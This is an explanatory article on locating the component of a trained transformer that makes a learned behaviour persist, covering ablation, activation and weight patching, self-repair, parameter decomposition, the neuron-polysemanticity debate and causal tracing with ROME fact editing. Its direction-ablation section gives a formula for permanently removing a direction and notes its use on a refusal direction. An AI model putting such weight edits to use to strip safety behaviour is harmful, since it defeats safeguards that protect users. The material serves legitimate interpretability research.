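# Finding the component that makes a learned behaviour last in a trained neural network

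## What would it mean for one component to control whether a behaviour lasts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which training sets so that the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Developers of language models usually train in several rounds. A model may first learn to continue text, then to answer questions politely, then to write code for a particular company, and each round changes values that earlier behaviour depended on. Some behaviours survive these changes and others fade. *Persistence* means that a behaviour still appears after a stated delay or pressure, such as further training on other data. Persistence may depend on the whole network, or on a part small enough to find and change. If such a part exists, a developer could use it to protect a safety behaviour against later training, or to make an unwanted behaviour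 fade, without changing the model's other abilities.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, commonly several dozen. Each layer computes an addition to every vector and leaves the existing contents in place, so a token's vector accumulates contributions from all the layers it has passed. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. If x stands for the stream, one layer performs two steps in a typical design:

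x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

The attention step moves information between tokens using *attention heads*, often dozens per layer. For each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each one before it, averages information from their vectors using these weights, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on each token separately and consists of thousands of *neurons*. In the simplest version, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

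The weights inside heads and neurons are among the network's *parameters*, which stay the same from one prompt to the next once training stops. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes for one prompt, and they don't carry over to the next unrelated run. Researchers often describe activations by *directions*. A direction is a vector v of length one, and if x is the stream's activation vector, the product x·v measures how much of that direction the stream contains. Subtracting (x·v)v from x removes the direction without changing anything at right angles to it. A direction doesn't have to match any single neuron, and many heads and neurons may contribute to it.

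*Pretraining* is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. In both stages, the training program computes a gradient for each parameter, which measures how a small change in that parameter would alter the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters. Many optimizers also store records, called the *optimizer state*. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The optimizer state affects the next update but not the network's current output, so it is an unusual candidate for the component that carries later behaviour.

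Fine-tuning can leave the original parameters unchanged. With a *low-rank adapter*, a developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B, which is tall and narrow, and A, which is short and wide. The network then uses W + BA in place of W. If W is square with 4,096 rows and the adapter has rank 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter holds 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The developer can later remove the adapter and recover the original network exactly.

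Here, a *component* is any part that an experimenter can change on its own: a neuron, head, layer, weight matrix, direction, adapter or block of optimizer state.

### Production, storage and persistence

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to add a safety warning to its replies about medicine doses, then trains it further on programming exercises that contain no medical questions. A researcher who says some component is "responsible" for the warning could mean any of three things.

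The component may *produce* the warning, meaning that its activity contributes to the output during the run in which the warning appears. The usual evidence comes from ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring what changes. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018) applied this method, borrowed from neuroscience, to a small network that steered a robot's metal loop along a wire. The researchers divided the neurons of one layer into ten groups, set each group's weights to zero in turn, and compared the network's chosen movements with those of the intact version. Only a few removals changed the movement by a large margin, and none completely destroyed the ability to perform an action. They compared outputs straight after each ablation and did not retrain the damaged networks, so the experiment tested which neurons help produce a behaviour but not which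 make it last.

The component may instead *store* the information needed for the warning, meaning that it contains the parameters that fine-tuning changed to create the behaviour. One component can store this information while another helps produce the warning. For example, MLP neurons in an early layer might store the association between drug names and warnings, while a head in a later layer carries the information to the position where the warning begins. Disabling either the neurons or the head would stop the warning, although only the neurons store the association.

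The component may instead *control persistence*, meaning that its state determines whether the warning still appears after the programming exercises. Evidence that a component produces the warning or stores the association does not establish this. Deleting the neurons that hold the association would remove the warning immediately, so its absence after the exercises would not show that those neurons control whether it lasts.

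### A two-by-two test

Testing whether a component controls persistence takes four measurements. An experimenter copies the network that gives the warning and changes the candidate component in the copy. She counts the warnings from both versions, gives both the same further training, with the same exercises in the same order, and counts again. The measurements before further training give the *short-term performance*, which should include general ability and use of the prompt as well as the warning. A third version, in which she changes a randomly chosen component of equal size, serves as a control. The table uses invented figures for the share of replies about doses that include the warning.

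| Network | Measured at once | Measured after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 80% |
| Candidate component changed | 90% | 5% |
| Random component of equal size changed | 90% | 78% |

With further training, the intact network loses 10 percentage points, the network with the changed candidate loses 85, and the control loses 12. The relevant figure is the extra loss compared with the intact network, which is 85 − 10 = 75 points for the candidate and 12 − 10 = 2 points for the random component. An experimenter who looked only at the first column would conclude that the candidate had nothing to do with warnings, and one who looked only at the second could not distinguish this result from plain deletion, where the candidate's row might be 8% and 5%.

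Changing a component could also preserve the behaviour. For example, warnings might fall from 90% to 20% in an intact network, but only to 85% in one with the component changed. Either result shows that the component matters for persistence in that network under that training. To show that it is sufficient as well as necessary, the experimenter would have to transplant it from a network where the warning lasts into one where it fades, and find that the warning now lasts there too.

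More than one mechanism could produce a positive result. Fine-tuning might have stored the association twice, in two sets of neurons, either of which can support the warning alone. Removing one set would leave the score at 90%, but the programming exercises would then overwrite the other set and the score would collapse. In that case, the removed component would be a spare copy with no special role in protecting the behaviour. The results in the table above would be the same if the component instead controlled how strongly new training alters the remaining set.

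The 90% in the middle row could also miss damage to the behaviour. If the change lowered the warning's probability from 0.99 to 0.6, the warning would still be counted as the most likely reply, but a little further training could make another reply more likely. Recording the probabilities would reveal this drop. It also helps to test a second, unrelated behaviour, because if that one disappears after the exercises too, the change has made the network more prone to forgetting in general. A single random component is a weak control, since it may happen to do nothing. Testing several randomly chosen components, with repeated training runs for each, shows how much the scores vary by chance.

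### Single and double dissociations

Neuropsychologists would call the invented result a *dissociation*, meaning that an intervention damages one ability and spares another. They have long worried that a single dissociation proves little. Damasceno (2010), in *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders*, points out that a patient may fail one task and pass another only because the first is harder, even though both draw on the same basic operations. Likewise, giving the warning after a thousand programming exercises may be harder than giving it today, in which case any moderate damage would show up first in the later measurement.

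The remedy is a second intervention with the reverse effect, which together with the first gives a *double dissociation*. Suppose that changing another component cut the warnings to 40% at once, but they rose to 78% after the same exercises, perhaps because the further training repaired a general-purpose head on the route to the output. Difficulty could not explain both results, because whichever test is harder, one of the changes damaged performance on the easier test but not on the harder one.

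Research on human memory followed the same course. In *Developing the Concept of Working Memory*, Baddeley (2021) recalls testing amnesic patients with the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington and finding their short-term memory preserved but their long-term memory greatly impaired. Other patients, with damage to the left hemisphere, could repeat back only about two digits but seemed to learn new material normally. Together, the two groups made a strong case for separate short-term and long-term systems. But whether the second group's learning looked normal depended on the test. One later patient with poor short-term memory, known as PV, learned pairs of words in her native Italian as fast as healthy people did, but learned none of eight Italian–Russian pairs in the time the comparison group took to learn them all. A claim that a change to a network leaves its short-term performance intact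 has the same weakness if it rests on a narrow set of tests.

Psychologists still disagree about what a double dissociation shows. Bormann (2026), in *Both dissociations need to be considered*, defends the view that short-term and long-term memory are separate stores. Critics of this view regard short-term memory as an activated part of long-term memory, with an added mechanism for order or attention. They cite a computational model of word repetition in which changing one value, the rate at which activation decays, produced qualitatively different errors. Bormann replies that the model simulates at most half of the double dissociation that he and his colleagues reported. If two interventions on a network had opposite effects, it would be safer to conclude only that present performance and persistence can vary separately, which leaves open whether each has its own module.

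### The precedent in biology

Biologists have interfered with the persistence of memory for decades, and we can borrow their experimental designs, though their results are not evidence about artificial networks, whose parts and learning rules are different. In the best-known case, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both of Henry Molaison's medial temporal lobes in 1953 to relieve epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reported that Molaison's IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, and that his memory quotient was 67. He and two similarly affected patients could remember a three-figure number for several minutes if nothing distracted them, but lost it as soon as their attention moved. Molaison's early memories seemed intact. Another patient, who lost only the front of the same region, including the uncus, kept an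 excellent memory. That patient serves as something like a control, though the removal extended 4 cm, compared with 8 cm in Molaison. Molaison's operation also removed several structures together, so we cannot attribute his memory loss to any one of them from his case alone.

Fruit flies allow a much finer intervention. A male rejected by an already mated female later courts such females less, and the length of the experience affects how long this lasts. Keleman, Krüttner and colleagues (2007), in *Function of the Drosophila CPEB protein Orb2 in long-term courtship memory*, deleted one region of Orb2, a protein that regulates the making of other proteins. The altered flies formed short-term memories normally but were impaired in forming long-term ones. This comparison is less direct than the two-by-two test because the two kinds of memory normally come from different training. According to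 Krüttner, Traunmüller and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic Orb2A Bridges Memory Acquisition and Late Memory Consolidation in Drosophila*, short-term memory comes from one hour with the female and long-term memory from five to seven. To make the comparison more direct, they gave all the males one hour of training and then fed them dopamine. Males with normal Orb2 remembered a day later, and males with the deletion did not.

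A still smaller change, a mutation at a single point in the protein, separated learning from lasting memory more sharply. According to InteractiveFly's *orb2*, an entry in an online guide to fly genes, flies with this mutation had intact learning and memory up to 24 hours but failed to stabilise the memory beyond 48. In all these cases Orb2 was altered before the flies learned, whereas the test for networks changes a component afterwards. Li and colleagues came closest to that test by engineering flies in which an enzyme could inactivate Orb2 on demand. When they switched on the enzyme a day after the long-term memory had formed, the memory weakened. The review *The role of CPEB family proteins in the nervous system function* notes that such a loss could mean a damaged memory or a failure to recall an undamaged one. Li and colleagues concluded that flies need working Orb2 both to form the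 memory and to recall it, so even this protein does more than control how long a memory lasts.

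## How do researchers search a trained network for the component behind a behaviour?

A large language model can have thousands of attention heads and more than a million neurons, so researchers can't run the two-by-two test on all of them and need a shortlist. They usually make one by looking for the components that produce or store the behaviour, because they can detect those effects without retraining the model.

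### The steps of a search

The experimenter first chooses a numerical measure of the behaviour. For the invented warning about medicine doses, she could count warnings, but a count misses small effects. A finer measure compares the network's scores for two possible next words: the first word of the warning and the word that would otherwise appear. The network converts these scores, called *logits*, into probabilities at the last step. If one word's logit exceeds another's by 2, that word is about 7.4 times as likely.

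The researcher also needs to measure what the intervention must leave unchanged, such as prediction error on ordinary text, accuracy on questions whose answers are in the prompt, or another behaviour learned in the same fine-tuning.

Next the researcher ranks the candidates with a score that is quick to compute, intervenes on those at the top, and compares the effects with those of intervening on random components. For a fair comparison, the random components should have as many weights as the candidate, come from the same layers, and be about as active. Activity matters because many neurons are almost inactive on any given prompt, and removing them does nothing.

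The last step is to repeat the measurement on prompts that were not used in the search. Suppose a model has 500 heads, none of which affects the warning, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest-ranked head will still appear to matter by about 3 points, because its random error is the largest of the 500. On new prompts, its apparent effect will fall to around zero. The new prompts should also use different wording, to check that the head responds to questions about doses and not only to the phrase "how many milligrams".

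This procedure can miss a component that makes a behaviour last. In the previous section's invented table, changing the candidate left the warning at 90% when measured immediately, so any ranking by immediate effect would put that component near the bottom. The alternative is to rank candidates by their effect after further training, which takes at least one training run per candidate. The methods below are therefore good at finding components that produce or store a behaviour, but they may miss one that controls whether it lasts.

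### What to put in place of a component

An experimenter who disables a component has to replace its output with something. *Zero ablation* sets the output to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to its average over a body of text, and *resampling ablation* replaces it with the same component's output on another prompt chosen at random.

A claim that a head matters for a behaviour is incomplete unless it includes the replacement the researchers used, because that choice can change the result completely. For example, a head might add 6 units to the warning's logit on prompts about doses and 4 units on all other prompts, so it adds 5 on average over a test set with equal numbers of both. On a dose prompt, zero ablation lowers the logit by 6 units, mean ablation by 1, and resampling from prompts on other subjects by 2, while resampling from other dose prompts leaves it unchanged. Zero ablation includes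 the 4 units that the head adds regardless of subject. Resampling from other subjects isolates the difference that the subject makes.

Zero may also be a value that the component never produces. Later layers then receive an input unlike any they received in training, and may fail for that reason alone. An average can have the same problem, because a head whose output is always either +1 or −1 can average 0. Resampling uses only outputs that the component does produce, but it may combine them with a context in which they never occur. Its results also vary from sample to sample, so the experimenter has to average over many samples.

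Ablation also works on directions. For a vector r of length one, the formula from the previous section becomes x − r(r·x). If x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), then r·x = 3, and the result is (3, 4) − 3(1, 0) = (0, 4). This is a zero ablation. If the activations had an average component of 2 along r, the mean ablation would give (2, 4). To find a candidate for r, researchers often average the activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, subtract the average on matched prompts that don't, and scale the result to length one. They can also make the removal permanent by replacing each matrix W that writes into the residual stream with W − r(rᵀW). The matrix's output then has no component along r. A later section covers the best-known use of this method, on a direction tied to refusing harmful requests.

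A random direction is a poor control for this kind of ablation. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts for an average of 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length, so removing it rarely changes anything. Almost any direction computed from real activations would look important by comparison. A stricter control is a direction computed the same way from two sets of prompts that differ in some unrelated respect.

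### A map of damage across layers

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used zero ablation to survey whole networks. They wanted to know whether damage to different parts of a language model causes different symptoms, as it does in people with aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage. They studied five models of about one billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

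In each layer, they damaged the seven weight matrices one at a time. Four belong to the attention step. The query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a head draws on, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix writes the result into the stream. The other three belong to the MLP step, where the gate and up matrices together compute the neurons' activations and the down matrix writes the neurons' contributions into the stream. Each time, they set 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the matrix's weights, chosen at random, to zero. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, repetition and drifting off the topic.

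MLP damage and attention damage were almost equally harmful. Across 112,426 outputs from damaged models, at least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of responses after MLP damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The mix of symptoms differed more clearly, with MLP damage leading more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, and attention damage doing disproportionate harm to fluency and to the text equivalent of pronunciation. Damage to early layers tended to affect grammar and meaning, while fluency suffered more from damage to layers somewhat past the middle. The overall distance between the two symptom profiles was small, at 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), but rose to 8.05 points when the researchers zeroed the whole matrix. Setting weights to their average instead of zero gave qualitatively similar results.

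The pattern is similar across model families, which suggests that it isn't an accident of one training run. But a whole matrix is a very large component, and a difference of a few points in the mixture of symptoms is far from showing that each ability has a separate site. Roll and colleagues describe their lesions as a stress test of the model's behaviour, not as a guide to what each part normally does. For someone searching for one learned behaviour, their map is most useful as a warning about side effects. A candidate in an early layer needs especially careful checks on grammar and meaning.

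Model size made a large difference. In a model of seven billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but damaging several at once brought the symptoms back. When the researchers zeroed 25% of the gate weights in several layers, 41% of outputs fell into repetition loops, compared with 2% after the same damage to the key weights. Single layers of the larger model may still matter. The layers may duplicate each other's work, the symptoms may be too coarse to reveal a small loss, or later layers may compensate for the damage during the run.

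### Self-repair

In *self-repair*, later components compensate for part of what an ablated component contributed, within the same run and without any change to the weights. Suppose a head adds 3 units to the logit of the right answer. When an experimenter ablates it, later heads add 2 more units than before, so the logit falls by only 1. The head's *direct effect* is 3, its *total effect* is 1, and the difference of 2 is the amount of self-repair.

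An experimenter who looked only at the total effect would underestimate the head's contribution by two thirds. She might also overlook the later heads, since they add those 2 units only when the first head is missing. To detect the repair, she can compare each component's direct contribution to the answer with and without the ablation. She can also ablate the head together with its suspected substitutes. If the loss then rises from 1 to 3, the substitutes account for all of the repair.

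McGrath and colleagues gave the phenomenon its early name in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They ablated attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements, and found that later attention layers compensated. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of a network during training, so the compensation is harder to explain. They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's score. When an ablation weakens that answer, these layers lower its score less, which accounts for part of the repair without requiring a spare copy of the information.

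In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the finding to single heads, several model families and ordinary training text. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the original effect. They found that the last normalisation step, which rescales the stream to a standard size before the network computes its logits, could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect. If an ablation shortens the vector from length 10 to length 8, this step makes everything that remains 25% larger than in the intact run, including the other contributions to the right answer. This repair would occur even if no other component responded to the ablation.

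A small ablation effect therefore shows that the network can do without the component on those prompts, given whatever replaced it, not that the component is unimportant. Self-repair also means that the previous section's spare-copy problem affects the test for persistence, because a warning that survives an ablation may now depend on substitutes that later training can overwrite. Measuring direct effects before the further training would show whether the network had started to rely on other parts.

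### Activation patching in both directions

Patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect. A *clean* prompt might ask how many ibuprofen tablets to take, and a *corrupted* prompt might use the same sentence structure to ask how many olives to eat. The experimenter runs the network on both, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves toward that of the run the activation came from. If the warning's score is 5 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run, and copying a head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises the score to 4, the copied activation has restored (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 75% of the difference.

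The experimenter can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one and see how much of the warning disappears. The two directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. The table shows what happens when two heads contribute to the warning and she patches only one of them.

| How the two heads combine | Clean activation copied into the corrupted run | Corrupted activation copied into the clean run |
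|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Warning appears | Warning stays |
| Both heads are necessary | No warning | Warning disappears |

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a head is sufficient, given everything else in that run. If either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, this test finds both. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether a head is necessary, and it misses both heads because the one left intact still produces the behaviour. A search in only one direction can therefore miss every component involved.

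The choice of prompts limits which components patching can find. If the clean prompt mentions a medicine and the corrupted prompt doesn't, patching finds the components that carry this difference. Components that detect that the user has asked a question, or that make the network write in English, do the same thing in both runs, so they score zero even though the warning depends on them.

### Gradient approximations

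Exact patching takes a separate run of the network for each component and each pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, so one pair would take 307,200 runs. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. If F is the behaviour measure and a is a component's activation, then

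effect of patching ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) × ∂F/∂a

with the gradient ∂F/∂a taken in the corrupted run. For example, if a neuron's activation is 2 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The estimate uses a straight-line approximation of F, so it can be badly wrong where F isn't linear. Suppose F stays at zero until the activation passes 5 and then rises one for one, so that F = max(0, a − 5). If the activation is 2 in the corrupted run and 8 in the clean run, patching raises F from 0 to 3. The gradient in the corrupted run is zero, so the estimated effect is zero and the search misses the neuron. In the clean run the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 6, twice the true effect. Averaging the gradient over many points between the two runs gives 0.5, and so the correct estimate of 0.5 × 6 = 3, but requires more passes through the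 network. Researchers commonly use the approximation to choose candidates and then measure their effects exactly by patching. This removes false positives but can't recover a component that the approximation missed.

Gradient methods have made it practical to search over single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built a gradient-based search over MLP neurons and applied it to subject–verb agreement, the rule that makes "keys" take "are" and "key" take "is". About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test. In another task, the model was given a city and had to name the capital of its state. The researchers found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing the activity of those neurons changed the answer.

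### Patching weights

Activation patching finds components that help produce a behaviour during a run, but these may not be where training stored it. For example, a head in a middle layer may collect signals from many earlier components and pass them on. Copying its activation would restore the behaviour even if fine-tuning had never changed the head's own weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead copy weights to look for the component that stores the behaviour. They replace one component's weights in a base model with those from a fine-tuned version of it, and run both models on the same prompt.

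Their test case was instruction following. Since no single next word shows whether a model is following an instruction, they used an internal measure. They ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, averaged the difference between the activations at a chosen layer and position, and took the resulting vector as a signature of the instructed state. F measures how closely a model's activations match this vector. A component's score is

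E = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_tuned − F_base)

averaged over many prompts. If the match is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the fine-tuned model and 0.35 after the transplant, then E = 0.15/0.6, and the component alone has recovered 25% of the difference.

To transplant a neuron, Sun and colleagues copy one column each of the gate and up matrices and one row of the down matrix, which together determine what activates the neuron and what it outputs. To transplant a head, they copy only the query and output weights, because several heads may share key and value weights. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they estimate the scores by multiplying the change that fine-tuning made to each weight by the gradient of F with respect to that weight. They still use exact patching for heads and to check the top-ranked candidates.

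The results suggested that components in shallow layers were the best candidates for storing what fine-tuning had added, while attention heads in the middle layers gathered and routed the signal, and later components turned it into text. Using the scores to decide how to merge several specialised models into one gave the best average performance of the methods the researchers compared. This is encouraging, but the scores could be useful for merging without accurately showing where a model stores what it learned.

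A high score means that a component's fine-tuned weights can move the base model towards the instructed state. It doesn't show that the fine-tuned model depends on those weights. Testing that would require replacing them with the base model's weights. A component with a low score may still matter. If fine-tuning made matching changes in two layers, neither change would have much effect alone, as in the second row of the table above.

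An experimenter could use weight patching to study persistence directly by comparing a copy of the model that kept the dose warning through the programming exercises with one that lost it. She could search for the weights that account for the difference. This would show her where the two copies ended up differing, but those weights might not be what made the warning last in one copy. To find out whether they were, she would still need to run the previous section's transplant test before the exercises began.

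### Splitting weights into new parts

All of these searches need a list of components to choose from, but the obvious components (heads, neurons and matrices) may not match the network's mechanisms. One mechanism might be spread over several heads, and one matrix might take part in hundreds of mechanisms. Researchers use *parameter decomposition* to try to derive the list from the network itself. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a version developed at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The researchers applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

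The method rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called *subcomponents*, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent is the product of a column vector u and a row vector vᵀ, so its output is u multiplied by the dot product of v and the input. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. A second network learns to predict how important each subcomponent is to the output for every token, from 0 to 1. Training favours a decomposition in which few subcomponents matter for any one token and the network's output stays the same when the others are partly or wholly ablated.

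Whether a subcomponent counts as unimportant depends on which combinations of ablations the researchers try. Suppose that on some prompt one subcomponent adds 2 units to a logit and another subtracts 2. Ablating both together changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant if researchers only tested removing all such parts together, even though removing either one alone would shift the output. Braun and colleagues therefore require the output to stay about the same under any combination of ablations of the unimportant parts. There are far too many combinations to test, so during training they use some random ones and some that an optimisation procedure picks to change the output as much as possible.

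This is a much stricter standard than removing one component at a time, and it can reveal some redundant components that single ablations miss. If either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the warning, the method can't label both unimportant, because some combination of ablations removes both. However, it also favours short lists, so it might label one important and the other unimportant. That does no harm when explaining a single output, but in a study of persistence, the subcomponent labelled unimportant could be the one that keeps the behaviour going after further training damages the other.

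A researcher at Goodfire later tested whether such a subcomponent could be used to destroy the same small model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. The researcher first adjusted the strength of 16 subcomponents that seemed related to German. An AI system had labelled each of them according to the text that activated it, and 13 of the labels referred to foreign languages in general. These adjustments often damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The researcher then adjusted only the subcomponent whose label mentioned German alone, in the value matrix of the last layer, by training a single number that multiplies it.

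Training turned the factor negative in the more successful runs. The model's prediction error on German rose to about 10.8 nats, the error of a uniform guess over its whole vocabulary, while its error on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. This took as few as 4 tokens of German text, compared with 32 for low-rank adapters trained for the same purpose. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, but Italian still suffered, and a closer look at the subcomponent indicated that it was not purely German. An adapter confined to the same value matrix damaged all three languages, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to protect them.

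The comparison favours the subcomponent, because the count of 4 tokens leaves out the large amount of German text already used in the decomposition. The model is also tiny and writes poorly in any language. Still, the result is a good example of a selective intervention with measured side effects. The researcher changed one number and checked English, three other languages and computer code, a broader set of spared abilities than many ablation studies include. The researcher did not train the model further on German, which could have shown how easily the ability would return.

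### Are single neurons the right unit?

Neurons would be the most convenient components to search, since every network has a fixed list of them. For years most researchers considered them a poor choice because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a small number of features that are easier to interpret. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues challenged the need for sparse autoencoders, reporting that MLP neurons gave equally sparse descriptions.

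On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the older view, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V-shaped contours. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to the faces of foxes and to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and extends to related ones during training. For example, one neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

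Cammarata's figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. According to passages of the essay quoted in the newsletter thezvi, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one of the two signs, positive or negative, that a neuron's activation can take. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. This is a fairer comparison than the 90% some readers use with the 1.7% of neurons he had managed to interpret in 2023, because that figure was also for GPT-2 XL. However, his tools have changed since then, and his criterion may have changed too. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The estimate depends much more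 on how generously the person or AI system labelling the neurons defines a main meaning.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the 2024 study of self-repair, objected on this point. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that labels for single neurons can add up to a complete account, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to something harmful when combined with others. Cammarata has described the essay as a working hypothesis, and a technical paper with fuller evidence was still to come when the dispute began.

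Cammarata has partly moved away from labels. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as writing that he now thinks of neurons "more as control flow", and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. That question is closer to what a search for components needs. An audit of what activates a neuron can suggest candidates, but only an intervention shows what depends on it. The intervention may also affect the neuron's offshoots. An experimenter who ablated the "iy" neuron to change how a model handles that spelling might also change how it handles "do it yourself", and she would notice only if she had included that phrase in her checks for unintended changes.

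*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Cammarata's proposal as a reason to study neurons and their circuits directly. Its title refers to communities of neurons, and the grammatical rule that Arora and colleagues studied required about 100 neurons. So even if neurons are the right unit for a search, the component behind a behaviour will often be a set of them.

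To study persistence, an experimenter must also be able to follow the unit through further training. A neuron keeps its position in the network, but its weights may change until it responds to something else. A direction or a subcomponent has no fixed position, so the experimenter has to compute it again from the new activations or weights and decide whether it is still the same. If she ablates the original direction after a thousand programming exercises and the warning survives, the warning may no longer depend on that direction, or the network may now represent the same information along a slightly different one.

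## Does finding where a fact is stored show where to edit it?

Researchers have tested the link between finding a component and changing a behaviour most thoroughly on simple facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Each fact has a single right answer, so an experimenter can replace it with a wrong one and check whether the change holds when the question is reworded. The place where a search finds a fact has mostly not been the best place to edit it, contrary to what we would expect. The reasons matter for anyone searching for the component that makes a behaviour last.

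### MLP layers as key–value memories

The idea that MLP steps store facts comes from the way they compute. If W_up holds the neurons' input weights, W_down holds their output vectors and f is the nonlinear function, the whole step is:

MLP(x) = W_down f(W_up x)

We can think of a neuron's input weights as a *key* and its output vector as the *value* stored under it. A neuron whose key matched "Space Needle" could add a vector that raises the logit of "Seattle". (These keys and values have nothing to do with the key and value matrices of the attention step.)

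*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) calls this the per-neuron view and contrasts it with a per-layer view. In the per-layer view, the key is the whole list of neuron activations, k = f(W_up x), and the down matrix W maps it to a value, v = Wk. Any pattern of activations can be a key, so a layer could store a fact without reserving a neuron for it. The editing methods below all use the per-layer view.

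### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed *causal tracing* to find the activations that carry a fact. It is a form of the activation patching described in the previous section and uses three runs:

1. In the clean run, the network completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the experimenter records every activation.
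2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer, so the network usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but resets the activation at one layer and one token to its clean value.

The *indirect effect* of a restored activation is the rise in the right answer's probability from the corrupted run to the restored run. In a Space Needle example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.301, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.3, about a third of what the noise had removed.

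Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the stream at layer 15, on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points. When they restored MLP and attention contributions separately at the same token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where the network produces its answer.

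Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP steps produced the effect or only passed it on. They restored an activation on the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the network identifies the subject in early layers, that MLP steps in the middle layers add stored information about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

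Like other patching into a corrupted run, tracing tests whether an activation is sufficient, not whether it is necessary. It is also imprecise, because one layer's MLP contribution is usually too small to restore much alone. Researchers therefore restore a window of neighbouring layers, often five or ten, so a result for "layer 15" may cover layers 10 to 20.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

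Meng and colleagues tested whether the middle MLP layers store facts by trying to write false ones into them. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (*ROME*), changes the down matrix W of a single layer so that it maps a subject's key to a new value.

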